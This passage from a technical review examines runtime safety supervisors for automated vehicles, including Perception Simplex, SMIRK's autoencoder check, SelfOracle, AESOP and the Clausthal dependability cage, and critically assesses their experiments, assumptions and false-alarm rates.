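Fog and haze weaken the lidar's beams, which shortens its range further. As a rule of thumb, the researchers have the car slow to about a third of its clear-weather limit in haze and a tenth in dense fog, which in the example is 6 km/h, about walking pace. They leave accurately calculating the lidar's range in bad weather to future work and rely on other methods to recognise the bad weather. If the lidar is known to be unreliable but the supervisor has found no missed obstacle, they suggest that the supervisor signal the nominal channel to pull over, since emergency braking would be an overreaction.

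### Braking for what the nominal channel missed

Perception Simplex runs the provable lidar detector alongside the nominal channel, which in the experiments was Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The supervisor compares the two sets of obstacles. If the lidar detector finds something that isn't on Apollo's list, the supervisor checks whether the car could hit it within the time the car needs to stop. If so, the supervisor overrides Apollo and brakes.

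The supervisor ignores objects that Apollo has already detected and objects that pose no risk of collision, which partly answers the objection that a road car can't stop for every object a laser registers. But it can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from a drifting plastic bag that Apollo rightly left off its list of obstacles, so it would brake for both.

The supervisor releases the brakes as soon as the nominal channel detects the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If Apollo misses the deer, the supervisor brakes, which slows the car and gives Apollo more time to detect it. Once Apollo detects the deer, the supervisor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the supervisor cannot judge that. It therefore does not protect against a nominal channel that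 detects an obstacle and then plans badly.

To test the design, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the path of a simulated car. The car started at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and one of ten distances from the vehicle, from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in each of three set-ups, for 2,400 runs in total. In the first, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, to show the best result braking could achieve. In the third, the supervisor was active, and the researchers deleted the obstacle from the list that Apollo sent to it.

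Below 17.71 metres per second, the supervised car had the same outcomes as the car that braked from the start. Some of those runs still ended in a collision, since a car doing 15 metres per second can't stop in 10 metres. Above that speed, the supervised car crashed more often than the car that braked from the start. It still sometimes stopped in time, partly because false detections made it brake early.

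The match supports the theory but doesn't test it closely. Only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, and at the highest of these, 15 metres per second, the car had about 6 metres to spare after detection. The runs therefore don't show whether the true limit is 17.7 metres per second or somewhat lower.

The researchers also tested how the supervisor affects normal driving. In a run with no injected fault and an obstacle in the next lane, it caused some extra braking, mainly because it detected the obstacle before Apollo did. This was a single slow scenario, starting at 1 metre per second, so it provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

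### Letting the planner try again

A supervisor whose only response is to brake will often leave the car stationary in a lane. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) addresses this problem for air taxis by adapting the design to them. *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), the same group's proposal for cars, adds a link in each direction between the supervisor and the nominal channel.

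When the nominal channel's proposed action fails the safety check, the supervisor uses the first link to send back the reason, such as the position of an obstacle missing from the planner's data. The planner then proposes a new action, perhaps a lane change. The car carries it out if it passes the check. Otherwise, the supervisor brakes.

The researchers prove that this procedure always ends in a safe action. Every action the car carries out either has passed the check or is the fallback, so the proof requires that the check never passes an unsafe action and that a safe fallback always exists. The proof also treats the car's state as fixed while the planner computes a second proposal. A real car keeps moving, so the supervisor has to request it early enough that braking will still work if the proposal fails the check.

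### Why lane detection is allowed and upstream functions are not

The second link lets the supervisor use some of the nominal channel's learned outputs. Safety standards normally forbid this because nobody can verify those outputs, which is why the supervisor is needed in the first place. But without lane positions, the supervisor will brake for a van parked safely in the next lane.

The researchers draw the driving software as a diagram to decide which outputs are acceptable. Each function is a box, and an arrow runs from one box to another if a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second. They call two functions independent if no chain of arrows leads from either to the other.

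By this definition, lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. Suppose the learned obstacle detector misses a stopped car and nothing else goes wrong. The fault does not affect the lane detector, so the lane lines are still correct. The supervisor finds the stopped car with its lidar, uses the lane lines to determine which lane the car is in, and brakes if it is in the way. The automated vehicle is as well protected against a missed obstacle as under Perception Simplex.

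An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector. For example, it might crop each image before the detector receives it. If it crops out the stopped car, the detector misses the car. Under Perception Simplex, the supervisor would still find the car with its lidar. But if the supervisor used the same cropping stage to choose where to look, it could miss the car too. Because one fault could then make both miss the car, *Synergistic Simplex* doesn't let the supervisor use upstream outputs. It also rules out downstream outputs, such as the planner's decisions, because they would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

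The proof for lane detection applies when lane detection is working. The researchers separately analyse what happens when the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault makes the planner act dangerously, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the supervisor. The chance of dangerous behaviour, given both faults, is then:

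- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no supervisor
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex

With illustrative values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 93%, 30% and 62%. The researchers describe the extra risk over Perception Simplex as marginal, but they prove only that the new design's risk lies between those of the other two. In this example, the new design roughly doubles the risk, from 30% to 62%. How much that matters depends on how often the two detectors fail at the same time.

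### Collisions and needless braking in simulation

The researchers tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator. The nominal channel was TransFuser++, a learned driver from *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023). The supervisor braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignored the rest.

The team imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The weather was clear and there was no other traffic. Each result below covers ten runs.

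| System | Own lane: runs with a collision | Own lane: routes completed | Next lane: runs with a collision | Next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both supervisors prevented every collision with the obstacle in the car's lane. The car never completed the route in these runs, because the simulation ended when it stopped. Perception Simplex also stopped the car for the harmless obstacle in the next lane in nine runs out of ten. Adding lane information cut that to three, mostly because the supervisor released the throttle instead of applying emergency braking. The car still took about 15 seconds to finish, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone, which had exceeded the safe speed.

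The ten collision-free runs add little to the safety case by themselves, because a system that crashed in a quarter of such runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash. Confidence in the system's safety has to come from the proof and its assumptions.

TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from a supervisor, so the team tested the replanning link separately in nuPlan, a simulator for planning software. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with a missed obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The team doesn't report a collision rate or results for the same planner without the link, so it is hard to say how much the link contributed. They have not yet tested both links together in one car.

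### Moving traffic and blocked lasers

The speed limit assumes that obstacles stand still. A car travelling at 17.7 metres per second takes about 2.4 seconds to stop. If another car is approaching in the same lane at 10 metres per second, it covers about 24 metres in that time. The supervisor would have to detect it from about 45 metres away, more than twice the guaranteed distance in the example. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, a car at that speed can't stop in time, whatever the range of its lidar.

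*Synergistic Simplex* notes that the guarantee still holds for vehicles moving away, because they leave more room to stop. The guarantee therefore suits motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, if the lidar is good enough for the speed. But a driver who cuts in can still suddenly leave too little room to stop.

The proof also assumes that the lidar gets a reading from every beam that meets a solid object, which dust, rain, glass and very dark or mirror-like surfaces can prevent. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, a mild requirement of about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for Waymo's lidar. *Synergistic Simplex* leaves sensor failures to other methods, which is a substantial gap in a supervisor meant to cope with worn or blinded parts. TransFuser++ also takes in lidar data, so if both channels use the same unit, one dirty window can degrade both.

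The most debatable assumption is that lane detection is correct. The researchers compare it to the usual assumption that the brakes work. They point out that a car with faulty lane detection may drift into oncoming traffic whatever its supervisor does, and that lane detection is a fairly mature technology. These are reasonable points, but an otherwise harmless lane error can become dangerous once the supervisor depends on lane detection. Suppose the detected lane lines are so wrong that a car stopped 20 metres ahead appears to be in the next lane. At 15 metres per second, full braking would stop the supervised car in about 15 metres. If it only released the throttle, slowing at an illustrative 1 metre per second squared, it would hit the stopped car at nearly 14 metres per second (49 km/h).

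### Two outputs from one network

*Synergistic Simplex* states that lane and obstacle detection are independent in TransFuser++. That is true under its definition, since neither output feeds the other, but the definition allows both to depend on a shared component. TransFuser++ is an end-to-end model, trained as a single network from sensor data to driving decisions. A shared encoder turns the camera and lidar data into internal features, which other parts of the network use to mark lanes and locate vehicles. In the diagram, the encoder would be a box with an arrow to each detector.

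If the encoder handles a scene badly, both outputs can be wrong. The theorem remains correct because it only covers cases in which lane detection works, but sharing an encoder changes how often the car is outside those cases. If each detector fails in one scene in a thousand and the failures are statistically independent, both fail in one scene in a million. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail in about 600 scenes in a million.

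That correlation is plausible. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, measured how often separate networks made errors on the same images. Even for networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, the correlation was close to 0.6. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation more, but their errors were still far from independent. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

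Those networks all did the same task, on small pictures of characters and everyday objects, so the figure doesn't apply directly to lanes and vehicles. There is some evidence that outputs that share features can fail separately. Jaeger and colleagues describe a night-time scene in which TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, planned a path that cut a turn and led into the opposing lane. Its map of the road, which came from the same encoder, was still quite accurate.

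The CARLA experiments can't show whether lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, because they imitate a missed obstacle by replaying commands from an empty road, which doesn't disturb the encoder. A more direct test would corrupt the encoder's inputs or features and count how often the lane lines and the obstacle list are both wrong in the same scene. Until somebody does this, the safer choice is to give the supervisor a lane detector with its own network and, if possible, its own camera, and then measure how often the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together.

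## SMIRK, an emergency brake that rejects unfamiliar images

Perception Simplex protects a car when its learned detector misses an obstacle. A learned detector can also report a pedestrian who isn't there and make the car brake unnecessarily. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency-braking system whose supervisor guards against such false detections.

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers, a group of Swedish companies and research institutes, published its code, data and complete safety case. SMIRK is a driver-assistance system rather than an ADS, so a human drives and SMIRK brakes only when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Its ODD is deliberately narrow, covering single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with clean sensors, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

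### From radar echo to brake command

When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision from the object's distance and relative speed. Nothing more happens until that time falls below 4 seconds. A car travelling at 70 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian reaches this threshold about 78 metres away.

SMIRK then passes the latest camera image to its pedestrian detector, a version of YOLOv5. This widely used open-source network draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. SMIRK treats a box that scores above 0.448 as a pedestrian. The supervisor then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data. If they do, and the detection also passes a final set of rules that exclude absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, SMIRK applies the brakes at full power.

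An alarm from this supervisor therefore prevents automatic braking, whereas an alarm in Perception Simplex applies the brakes. This design follows from the hazard analysis, in which Borg and colleagues judged that a missed pedestrian could easily be fatal but that the driver could still brake. Needless emergency braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A driverless car would need a different fallback, such as slowing down, because nobody would brake for a pedestrian whom the supervisor had wrongly rejected.

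The supervisor examines an image only after the detector has found a pedestrian in it, so it cannot catch pedestrians that the detector misses.

### Reconstruction error and its threshold

The supervisor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's compresses each picture to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size. That is too few to store every detail, so the network learns a way of compressing that works for the training pictures. It should therefore do well at rebuilding a pedestrian like those in the training pictures and badly at rebuilding a traffic cone.

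The difference between the original and the rebuilt picture is the reconstruction error. SMIRK computes it as

error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where xᵢ is one of the n pixel values in the original and xᵢ′ is the corresponding value in the rebuilt picture. The supervisor rejects the detection if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, this corresponds to a typical difference of √0.004, or about 6% of the brightness range.

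The developers set the threshold using validation images that contained pedestrians and a few cylinders. They chose a value that rejected roughly as many images as there were cylinders. The rejected images might not be the ones with cylinders, so they also plotted the errors for each type of object. At close range, the errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped, which the developers attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. They therefore switched the check off for objects less than 10 metres away.

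The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone altered too few pixels to stand out from the background. They got the best results by cropping the image to the detector's box and stretching the crop to the proportions of an average pedestrian.

Once the supervisor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. This is convenient in an ODD with only one object at a time, but a single bad frame can disable the emergency brake for a real pedestrian.

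### What the supervisor gained and what it cost

Borg and colleagues generated their images with eight simulated people and five geometric shapes. They trained the system on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and on a cylinder. For their own tests, they used another man and woman, a sphere and a cone. Engineers from a partner company that had not developed the networks then verified the system with a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid.

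These are the results for images within 80 metres:

| Test | False detections, detector alone | False detections, with supervisor | Missed pedestrians, detector alone | Missed pedestrians, with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test (105,588 images) | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Independent verification (158,066 images) | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

The supervisor rejected every geometric shape. The remaining false detections were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, so braking would have been correct. The detector alone exceeded its limit of one false detection per thousand images in both tests, but SMIRK stayed well within the limit with the supervisor added.

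The supervisor caused only 20 extra misses in the developers' test, but it multiplied the misses by 14 in the verification. Of the 2,762 extra misses in the verification, 2,546 (92%) were images of the road worker. The detector alone had found the worker in 99.9% of images, but the supervisor then rejected nearly 4% of those correct detections, probably because work clothes look unlike anything in the training data. This weakness matters because road workers spend much of their day exposed to traffic.

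Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but one of these results is doubtful. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to fail, where a sequence fails if SMIRK misses the pedestrian in more than one image. The test allowed 3% to fail. With the supervisor, 2.3% failed, which is within the tested limit but not the written one. With the detector alone, only 0.13% failed.

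The team also tested the whole system in 38 driving scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It still hit two pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres from the car.

These runs could easily have missed the problem with the road worker, who appeared in four scenarios and their four variations. If the supervisor had a 3.8% chance of rejecting the worker in each, SMIRK would still pass all eight about 74% of the time.

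The developers acknowledge the limits of their safety case. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery hardly varied, so the system encountered very few things that were not pedestrians. All the people shared one radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, much simpler one. The team has not analysed how well the argument would apply to a real car and warns against using SMIRK in one. Even for this tiny ODD, the safety case needed 34 items of evidence and documentation.

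### SelfOracle and a run of images

SMIRK's supervisor judges one detected object at a time. SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019) presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead applies reconstruction error to a stream of whole camera images to predict when a car will crash or leave the road.

SelfOracle sets its threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate. The car first drives in normal conditions while an autoencoder rebuilds each image. The researchers then fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that are never negative, to the resulting errors. If they accept a false-alarm rate of ε, the threshold is

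θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(e) is the fitted probability that an error is no larger than e. In their worked example, a rate of 5% puts the threshold at about 1.5 times the average error, and a rate of 1% puts it at about 1.7 times. On the road, SelfOracle averages the errors from the last few images before comparing them with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

The researchers tested this on three simulated tracks with three steering networks that had learned to drive in sunshine. Most of the 72 runs added darkness, rain, snow or fog, whose intensity rose and fell as the car drove. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in the three-second window that ended about four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

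With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the autoencoder with the highest coverage warned of 405 of the 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of safe windows in normal conditions, but in 11.9% when the researchers had altered the weather or light. At the 1% setting, coverage fell to 56%, and false alarms fell to 0.2% in normal conditions and 5.2% in altered ones.

Another type of autoencoder, with the same training data and the same 5% rule, caught only 19 of the 526 failures. The rule uses only data from safe driving, so it can control false alarms but can't guarantee how many failures the autoencoder catches. Engineers have to measure that separately, on failures.

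SelfOracle performed almost as well when it had to predict failures six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result, because the simulated weather worsened gradually and the images looked abnormal long before the car failed. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the images do not look abnormal beforehand.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 360 false alarms an hour. Many would come in bursts, as the car passes one odd-looking building for several seconds, but even a few dozen separate interventions an hour would make a car unusable.

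Almost all of these alarms would be false. Suppose that 1 frame in 100,000 is dangerous and that the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones. In 100,000 frames, it raises 0.95 real alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

This also explains why test results can look better than performance on the road. In SelfOracle's test under altered conditions, 28% of alarms at the 5% setting were real, but nearly 6% of the windows in that test came before a failure. If only 1 window in 10,000 came before a failure, about 1 alarm in 600 would be real, even with the lower false-alarm rate that SelfOracle achieved in normal weather.

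SMIRK avoids much of this problem because it runs the autoencoder only when the radar predicts a collision and the detector has found a pedestrian. These moments are rare, and a much larger share of them are dangerous. But any false alarm comes when the car may need to brake.

### What averaging over frames gains

Averaging reduces false alarms if the errors in successive frames are independent. Suppose a monitor's scores for safe frames follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the 1% false-alarm rate. If dangerous frames have a mean score of 3.97 and the same spread, the monitor catches 95% of them.

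The average of five independent frames has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The threshold is now 5.2 of these standard deviations above the mean for safe driving, and false alarms drop from 360 an hour to about one every 280 hours.

Averaging delays the alarm, because the average still includes safe frames when the danger first appears. The monitor raises the alarm a little over half the time when three of the five frames are dangerous, and 97% of the time when four are. The alarm typically comes 0.2 or 0.3 seconds later than it would from a single frame. A car at 20 metres per second travels 4 to 6 metres in that time, so its stopping distance on a dry road grows from 43 metres to as much as 49.

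But successive camera frames are far from independent. If the scores of any two of the five frames have a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts false alarms only from 360 to about 275 an hour. The engineers would need to average over a longer period, so that the frames differ more. Averaging over three seconds could delay the alarm by a second or two, and the car travels 20 metres each second.

### A language model that reasons about odd scenes

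A monitor can also reduce false alarms by checking whether an odd scene is dangerous before acting on it. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues built AESOP, a monitor that does this in two stages (*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, 2024).

The fast stage describes the scene in words and uses a language model to turn the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with those stored from earlier safe trips and raises an alarm if the scene differs more from its closest matches than 95% of the stored scenes do from theirs. The slow stage uses a larger language model to assess whether the anomaly is a hazard and, if so, which fallback to use.

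The researchers tested the fast stage in the CARLA simulator on scenes based on documented failures, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard or a lorry carrying traffic lights. With embeddings from Mistral, a fairly small language model, it flagged 95% of the abnormal scenes and 5% of the normal ones. GPT-4, asked directly whether each scene was abnormal, flagged 74% and 19%. The comparison was uneven because the Mistral monitor received a correct list of objects, without the perception errors a real car would make, while GPT-4 worked from the output of an object detector.

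A version that compared camera images directly, using the image model CLIP, flagged 86% of abnormal scenes and 5% of normal ones. But the stored images included normal views of the same routes. When the researchers stored images only from other routes, the false alarm rate rose to 57%, because the unseen streets looked new. A robotaxi with such a monitor might raise alarms throughout its first day in a new district.

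Sinha and colleagues tested the slow stage on written scenarios for an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. If these rates and Mistral's carried over to a car processing 10 frames a second, the slow stage would cut false alarms from 1,800 an hour to 180. It would also lower the share of hazards caught from 95% to about 85%, because it would dismiss some real ones.

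In the team's 2024 measurements, GPT-4, which runs the slow stage, took 19 seconds on average to reason about a scene. A car at 20 metres per second would travel about 380 metres in that time. AESOP's controller therefore plans a path that keeps at least one fallback within reach until the answer arrives, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, the controller always reached the fallback that the language model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay did so in only 23%. But the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, and a car waiting 19 seconds would need far more room.

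### Newer monitors on driving data

Researchers have since found better ways to measure unfamiliarity than a small autoencoder. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used large image networks already trained on huge general collections of pictures. Their monitor extracts features from each training image, estimates how common each combination is, and flags new images whose combination is rare. It outperformed existing detectors on 12 real and synthetic driving datasets, and it worked for new objects as well as for changes in weather or light. The researchers add that autoencoders trained on limited data usually capture too little of a complex scene.

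Other work predicts failures directly. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor on simulated drives by Baidu's Apollo driving software, some of which ended in collisions. The monitor uses the objects Apollo detects, their predicted movements, and Apollo's planned path and control commands to estimate whether the car will crash within three seconds. The researchers then used a program to search for scenarios in which the monitor was wrong, and retrained the monitor on those it found.

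At a setting meant to flag 5% of safe frames, EvoEye's monitor caught 15 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best earlier method in one scenario and 24 points more in another. It took only 6 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor. But at 10 frames a second, flagging 5% of safe frames means 1,800 false alarms an hour, far too many for the vehicle to stop each time. The researchers also note that three seconds may not be enough time to intervene.

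False alarms matter much less before release, when they waste only computing time. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, forecast the car's possible future states during simulation to identify near misses, then searched for similar scenarios in which the car failed. Their method found 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor.

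Some recent driving models also generate text explanations of their decisions, which a supervisor can check. *Drive the Thoughts* monitors whether a model's stated reasoning is consistent with its planned path. If the explanation supports stopping but the planned path continues, the model has made an error, even if the scene looks ordinary.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The warning from Ferreira and colleagues that familiar inputs can be unsafe and unfamiliar ones harmless applies to SMIRK too. Its tests contain examples of every combination:

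| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | A pedestrian in ordinary clothes, fully in view | A pedestrian partly outside the image |
| Unfamiliar image | The road worker | A cone that the detector takes for a pedestrian |

An autoencoder tries to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but safety depends on whether the detector is right. SMIRK's supervisor was right to reject the cone and wrong to reject the road worker. It could do nothing about pedestrians at the edge of the image. The detector missed them in 165 of the 1,031 verification images of this kind, even though the developers had required such partial views in the data.

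Unfamiliarity is still useful evidence of error. When Keser and colleagues filtered out the images their monitor rated least familiar, a network that labels each part of a street scene performed better on the rest. Naveed and colleagues note that the correct answer is often unavailable at runtime, so engineers use changes in the data as a stand-in for errors.

Defenders of these monitors can also reply that the monitors are meant to mark where a detector's test results apply, not to find its errors. A measured error rate applies only to images like those in the test. Suppose that 98% of images on the road are like that and that the detector fails on 0.2% of them. The other 2% are unfamiliar, and nobody knows how often it fails on those. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%. A supervisor that rejects the unfamiliar images removes this uncertainty about the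 detector, even if the detector was right about most of them.

This is a good argument if two conditions hold. First, rejecting an image must lead to a safe outcome, which in SMIRK depends on an attentive driver. Second, the supervisor's boundary must match the range of images tested, and SMIRK's did not. The verification included the road worker, and the detector did almost perfectly, so the test results applied. The supervisor still rejected many of those images because its autoencoder had learned only from the training data.

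Engineers could fit the autoencoder to the verification images as well. They would then need fresh images to test the supervisor and might have to repeat the work whenever a new release changed the training data. Even a well-fitted image monitor would pass an ordinary-looking pedestrian in an untested traffic situation.

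## The Clausthal dependability cage, which asks whether a situation was tested

SMIRK's supervisor compares camera images with training images. The dependability cage, a supervisor from Andreas Rausch's research group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, instead compares traffic situations with those that engineers tested before release. Mauritz describes the cage in detail and tries it out on a lane-change assistant in a doctoral thesis from the group, *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration of System Development* (2019).

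The cage has two monitors. The rule monitor, which Mauritz calls "qualitative", checks whether the car's next action satisfies the written safety rules. The situation monitor, or "quantitative" monitor, checks whether the current traffic situation matches one from a successful test. The cage classifies the car as safe only if both checks succeed. The second check is there because the rules may be incomplete, so a car could obey all of them in a situation nobody considered when writing them.

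### From a list of vehicles to an abstract situation

The cage describes each situation with a few labels, which engineers derive from the safety requirements. Exact positions and speeds almost never repeat on a motorway, so a monitor that compared them would hardly ever find a match among the tested situations.

For example, one requirement forbids the assistant to move into the left lane if a vehicle there is approaching from behind at least 5 metres per second faster. This rule depends only on whether the difference in speed is above or below 5, so two labels are enough. If another requirement sets a limit at 10 metres per second, the cage needs three:

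- LOWER for less than 5 metres per second
- MID for 5 to 10
- HIGHER for 10 or more

Suppose the automated car is in the right lane at 30 metres per second, and a car behind it in the left lane is doing 38. The speed difference is 8 metres per second, which is labelled MID. The abstract situation combines this label with the other car's lane and position, and similar labels for the other vehicles and the road. The rule monitor uses these labels to determine that the car must not move left, and it raises an alarm if the assistant tries to. The situation monitor searches its store of tested situations for the same combination.

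The cage also keeps a short history of recent abstract situations. If a situation isn't in the store, or if the assistant breaks a rule, the cage saves this history so that engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator. The labels don't include every vehicle's actual speed, which the simulator needs, so the engineers choose values that fit the labels. If the assistant passes the new test, they add the test's situations to the store. The store is valid only for the software version they tested.

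The cage gets its list of vehicles from the car's own perception software, so neither monitor can react to a vehicle that this software misses. Mauritz leaves perception errors to other methods.

### Mauritz's study of a lane-change assistant

The assistant was part of an industrial motorway pilot. One of the project's partners wrote 24 simulated tests from its requirements. The tests lasted just under 15 minutes in total. Engineers judged that the assistant had passed 22 of them, but the rule monitor gave it a pass on only 16. The two verdicts agreed on 14 tests.

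Mauritz attributes three of the monitor's eight rejections to real faults in how the assistant changed lanes, although the engineers had passed those tests. The other five came from missing data about motorway exits and a disagreement over how to treat unknown lane markings. The monitor also passed both tests that the engineers had failed, because it checks whether the car is safe, not whether it completes the intended manoeuvre.

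The rules were difficult to write. One requirement was originally that the assistant prevent a lane change if the car was more than 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane. Every lane change takes the car further than that, so the monitor rejected all of them until Mauritz limited the rule to lane changes that had not yet begun.

The 16 tests that the monitor passed produced a store of 77 different abstract situations. Mauritz then ran the assistant in random simulated traffic and on recordings from the German motorways A2 and A39.

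| Drive | Length | Different situations | Share of drive already tested | Share of drive breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulated traffic (four runs) | 10 to 11 minutes each | 488 to 624 | 12% to 17% | 0% to 2.2% |
| A39 recording | 6 min 34 s | 974 | 1.57% | 1.98% |
| A2 recording | 5 min 53 s | 1,078 | 0.68% | 2.70% |

The cage therefore classed more than 98% of the real motorway driving as untested. Mauritz explains that engineers tend to write the simplest scene that tests a requirement, such as a single slow vehicle ahead, while real motorways are much busier. The original tests also had only two lanes, and the A2 has three. Slow logging raised the percentage slightly, because the software saved only 266 of the 301 situations it should have recorded across the 24 tests.

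Mauritz next used the A2 log to write seven more realistic tests, with about ten other vehicles in each. These increased the store from 77 situations to 369 and the tested share of the A2 recording from 0.68% to 10.37%.

This shows that feeding road data back into simulation works, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Mauritz measured it on the same recording that had supplied the tests, and did not repeat the measurement on the A39. The assistant also broke rules in three of the seven new tests, and Mauritz could not repair it without the source code. Because there were so few tests, Mauritz counted the situations from those three anyway. Some of the 369 "tested" situations therefore came from tests the assistant had failed.

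The assistant never controlled a car in this study. Mauritz had no prototype vehicle and replayed the recordings, so the assistant's decisions could not affect the surrounding traffic.

### Too coarse or too fine

The results depend heavily on how much detail the labels keep. With coarse labels, a situation can count as tested when nobody has tested anything close to it. In the lane-change example, HIGHER covers every car that is at least 10 metres per second faster. Suppose the engineers test the assistant with a car 100 metres behind that is 12 metres per second faster and would arrive in about 8 seconds. On a motorway without a speed limit, a car at the same distance might be 40 metres per second faster and arrive in 2.5 seconds. If the other labels match, the cage treats the second case as tested, even though the assistant has far less time to react.

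More labels would separate the two cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of six positions around the car is either empty or occupied by a vehicle with one of three speed labels, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. With ten speed labels there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, before the engineers have added distances, weather or road layout, and almost every moment would count as untested.

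The first of Mauritz's two arguments for the level of detail in the study is that the labels come from the requirements, so they match the level at which engineers already think about safe behaviour. This makes the logs easy to read, but the requirements may still leave out something that matters. If wet roads aren't in the requirements, a test on a dry road will also count as a test on a wet one.

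The second argument is empirical. If the labels were too coarse, the assistant should sometimes break a rule in a situation that the cage classifies as tested. This never happened in simulation or on the recordings, which Mauritz takes as a sign that the abstraction was adequate.

But there is very little evidence from real roads. The tested share was 0.68% of one recording and 1.57% of the other, which comes to less than nine seconds of driving. The simulated runs add about six minutes, but with perfect sensor data and few violations. The check also relies on the rule monitor, which uses the same labels and so can't detect a danger the labels leave out. If the labels were very fine, the check would pass automatically, because no situation on the road would match a tested one.

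A stronger test would simulate many concrete versions of one abstract situation and measure how often the assistant behaves unsafely. If it behaves safely in some versions and unsafely in others, the labels are too coarse.

There is stronger evidence that the labels were too fine for the number of tests available. Even with 369 situations in the store, a car that switched to its fallback in every untested situation would have spent about 90% of the A2 drive in fallback. Most of those switches would have been false alarms, because the assistant broke a rule in less than 3% of the drive.

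For now, the situation monitor is more useful for finding new tests than for controlling a car. Mauritz expects new situations to become rarer as the store grows, at least on motorways, and proposes collecting them with a large fleet. A decline is plausible, but six-minute recordings are too short to show how far the rate would fall. The A2 drive produced an average of three new situations per second, and Mauritz expects city streets to produce many situations that don't occur on motorways.

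### A remote centre that receives the alarm

Mauritz left open what the car should do after an alarm. The group's later work addresses this by connecting the cage to a remote control centre, where a human operator can take responsibility for the vehicle. A 2021 German law requires a technical supervisor of this kind for driverless vehicles.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for an automated parcel van. The project implemented the rule monitor but not the situation monitor. The rule monitor calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering angle. If the lidar detects an obstacle inside the zone, the van makes an emergency stop. It also stops if the camera image becomes too blurred, for example because leaves cover the lens.

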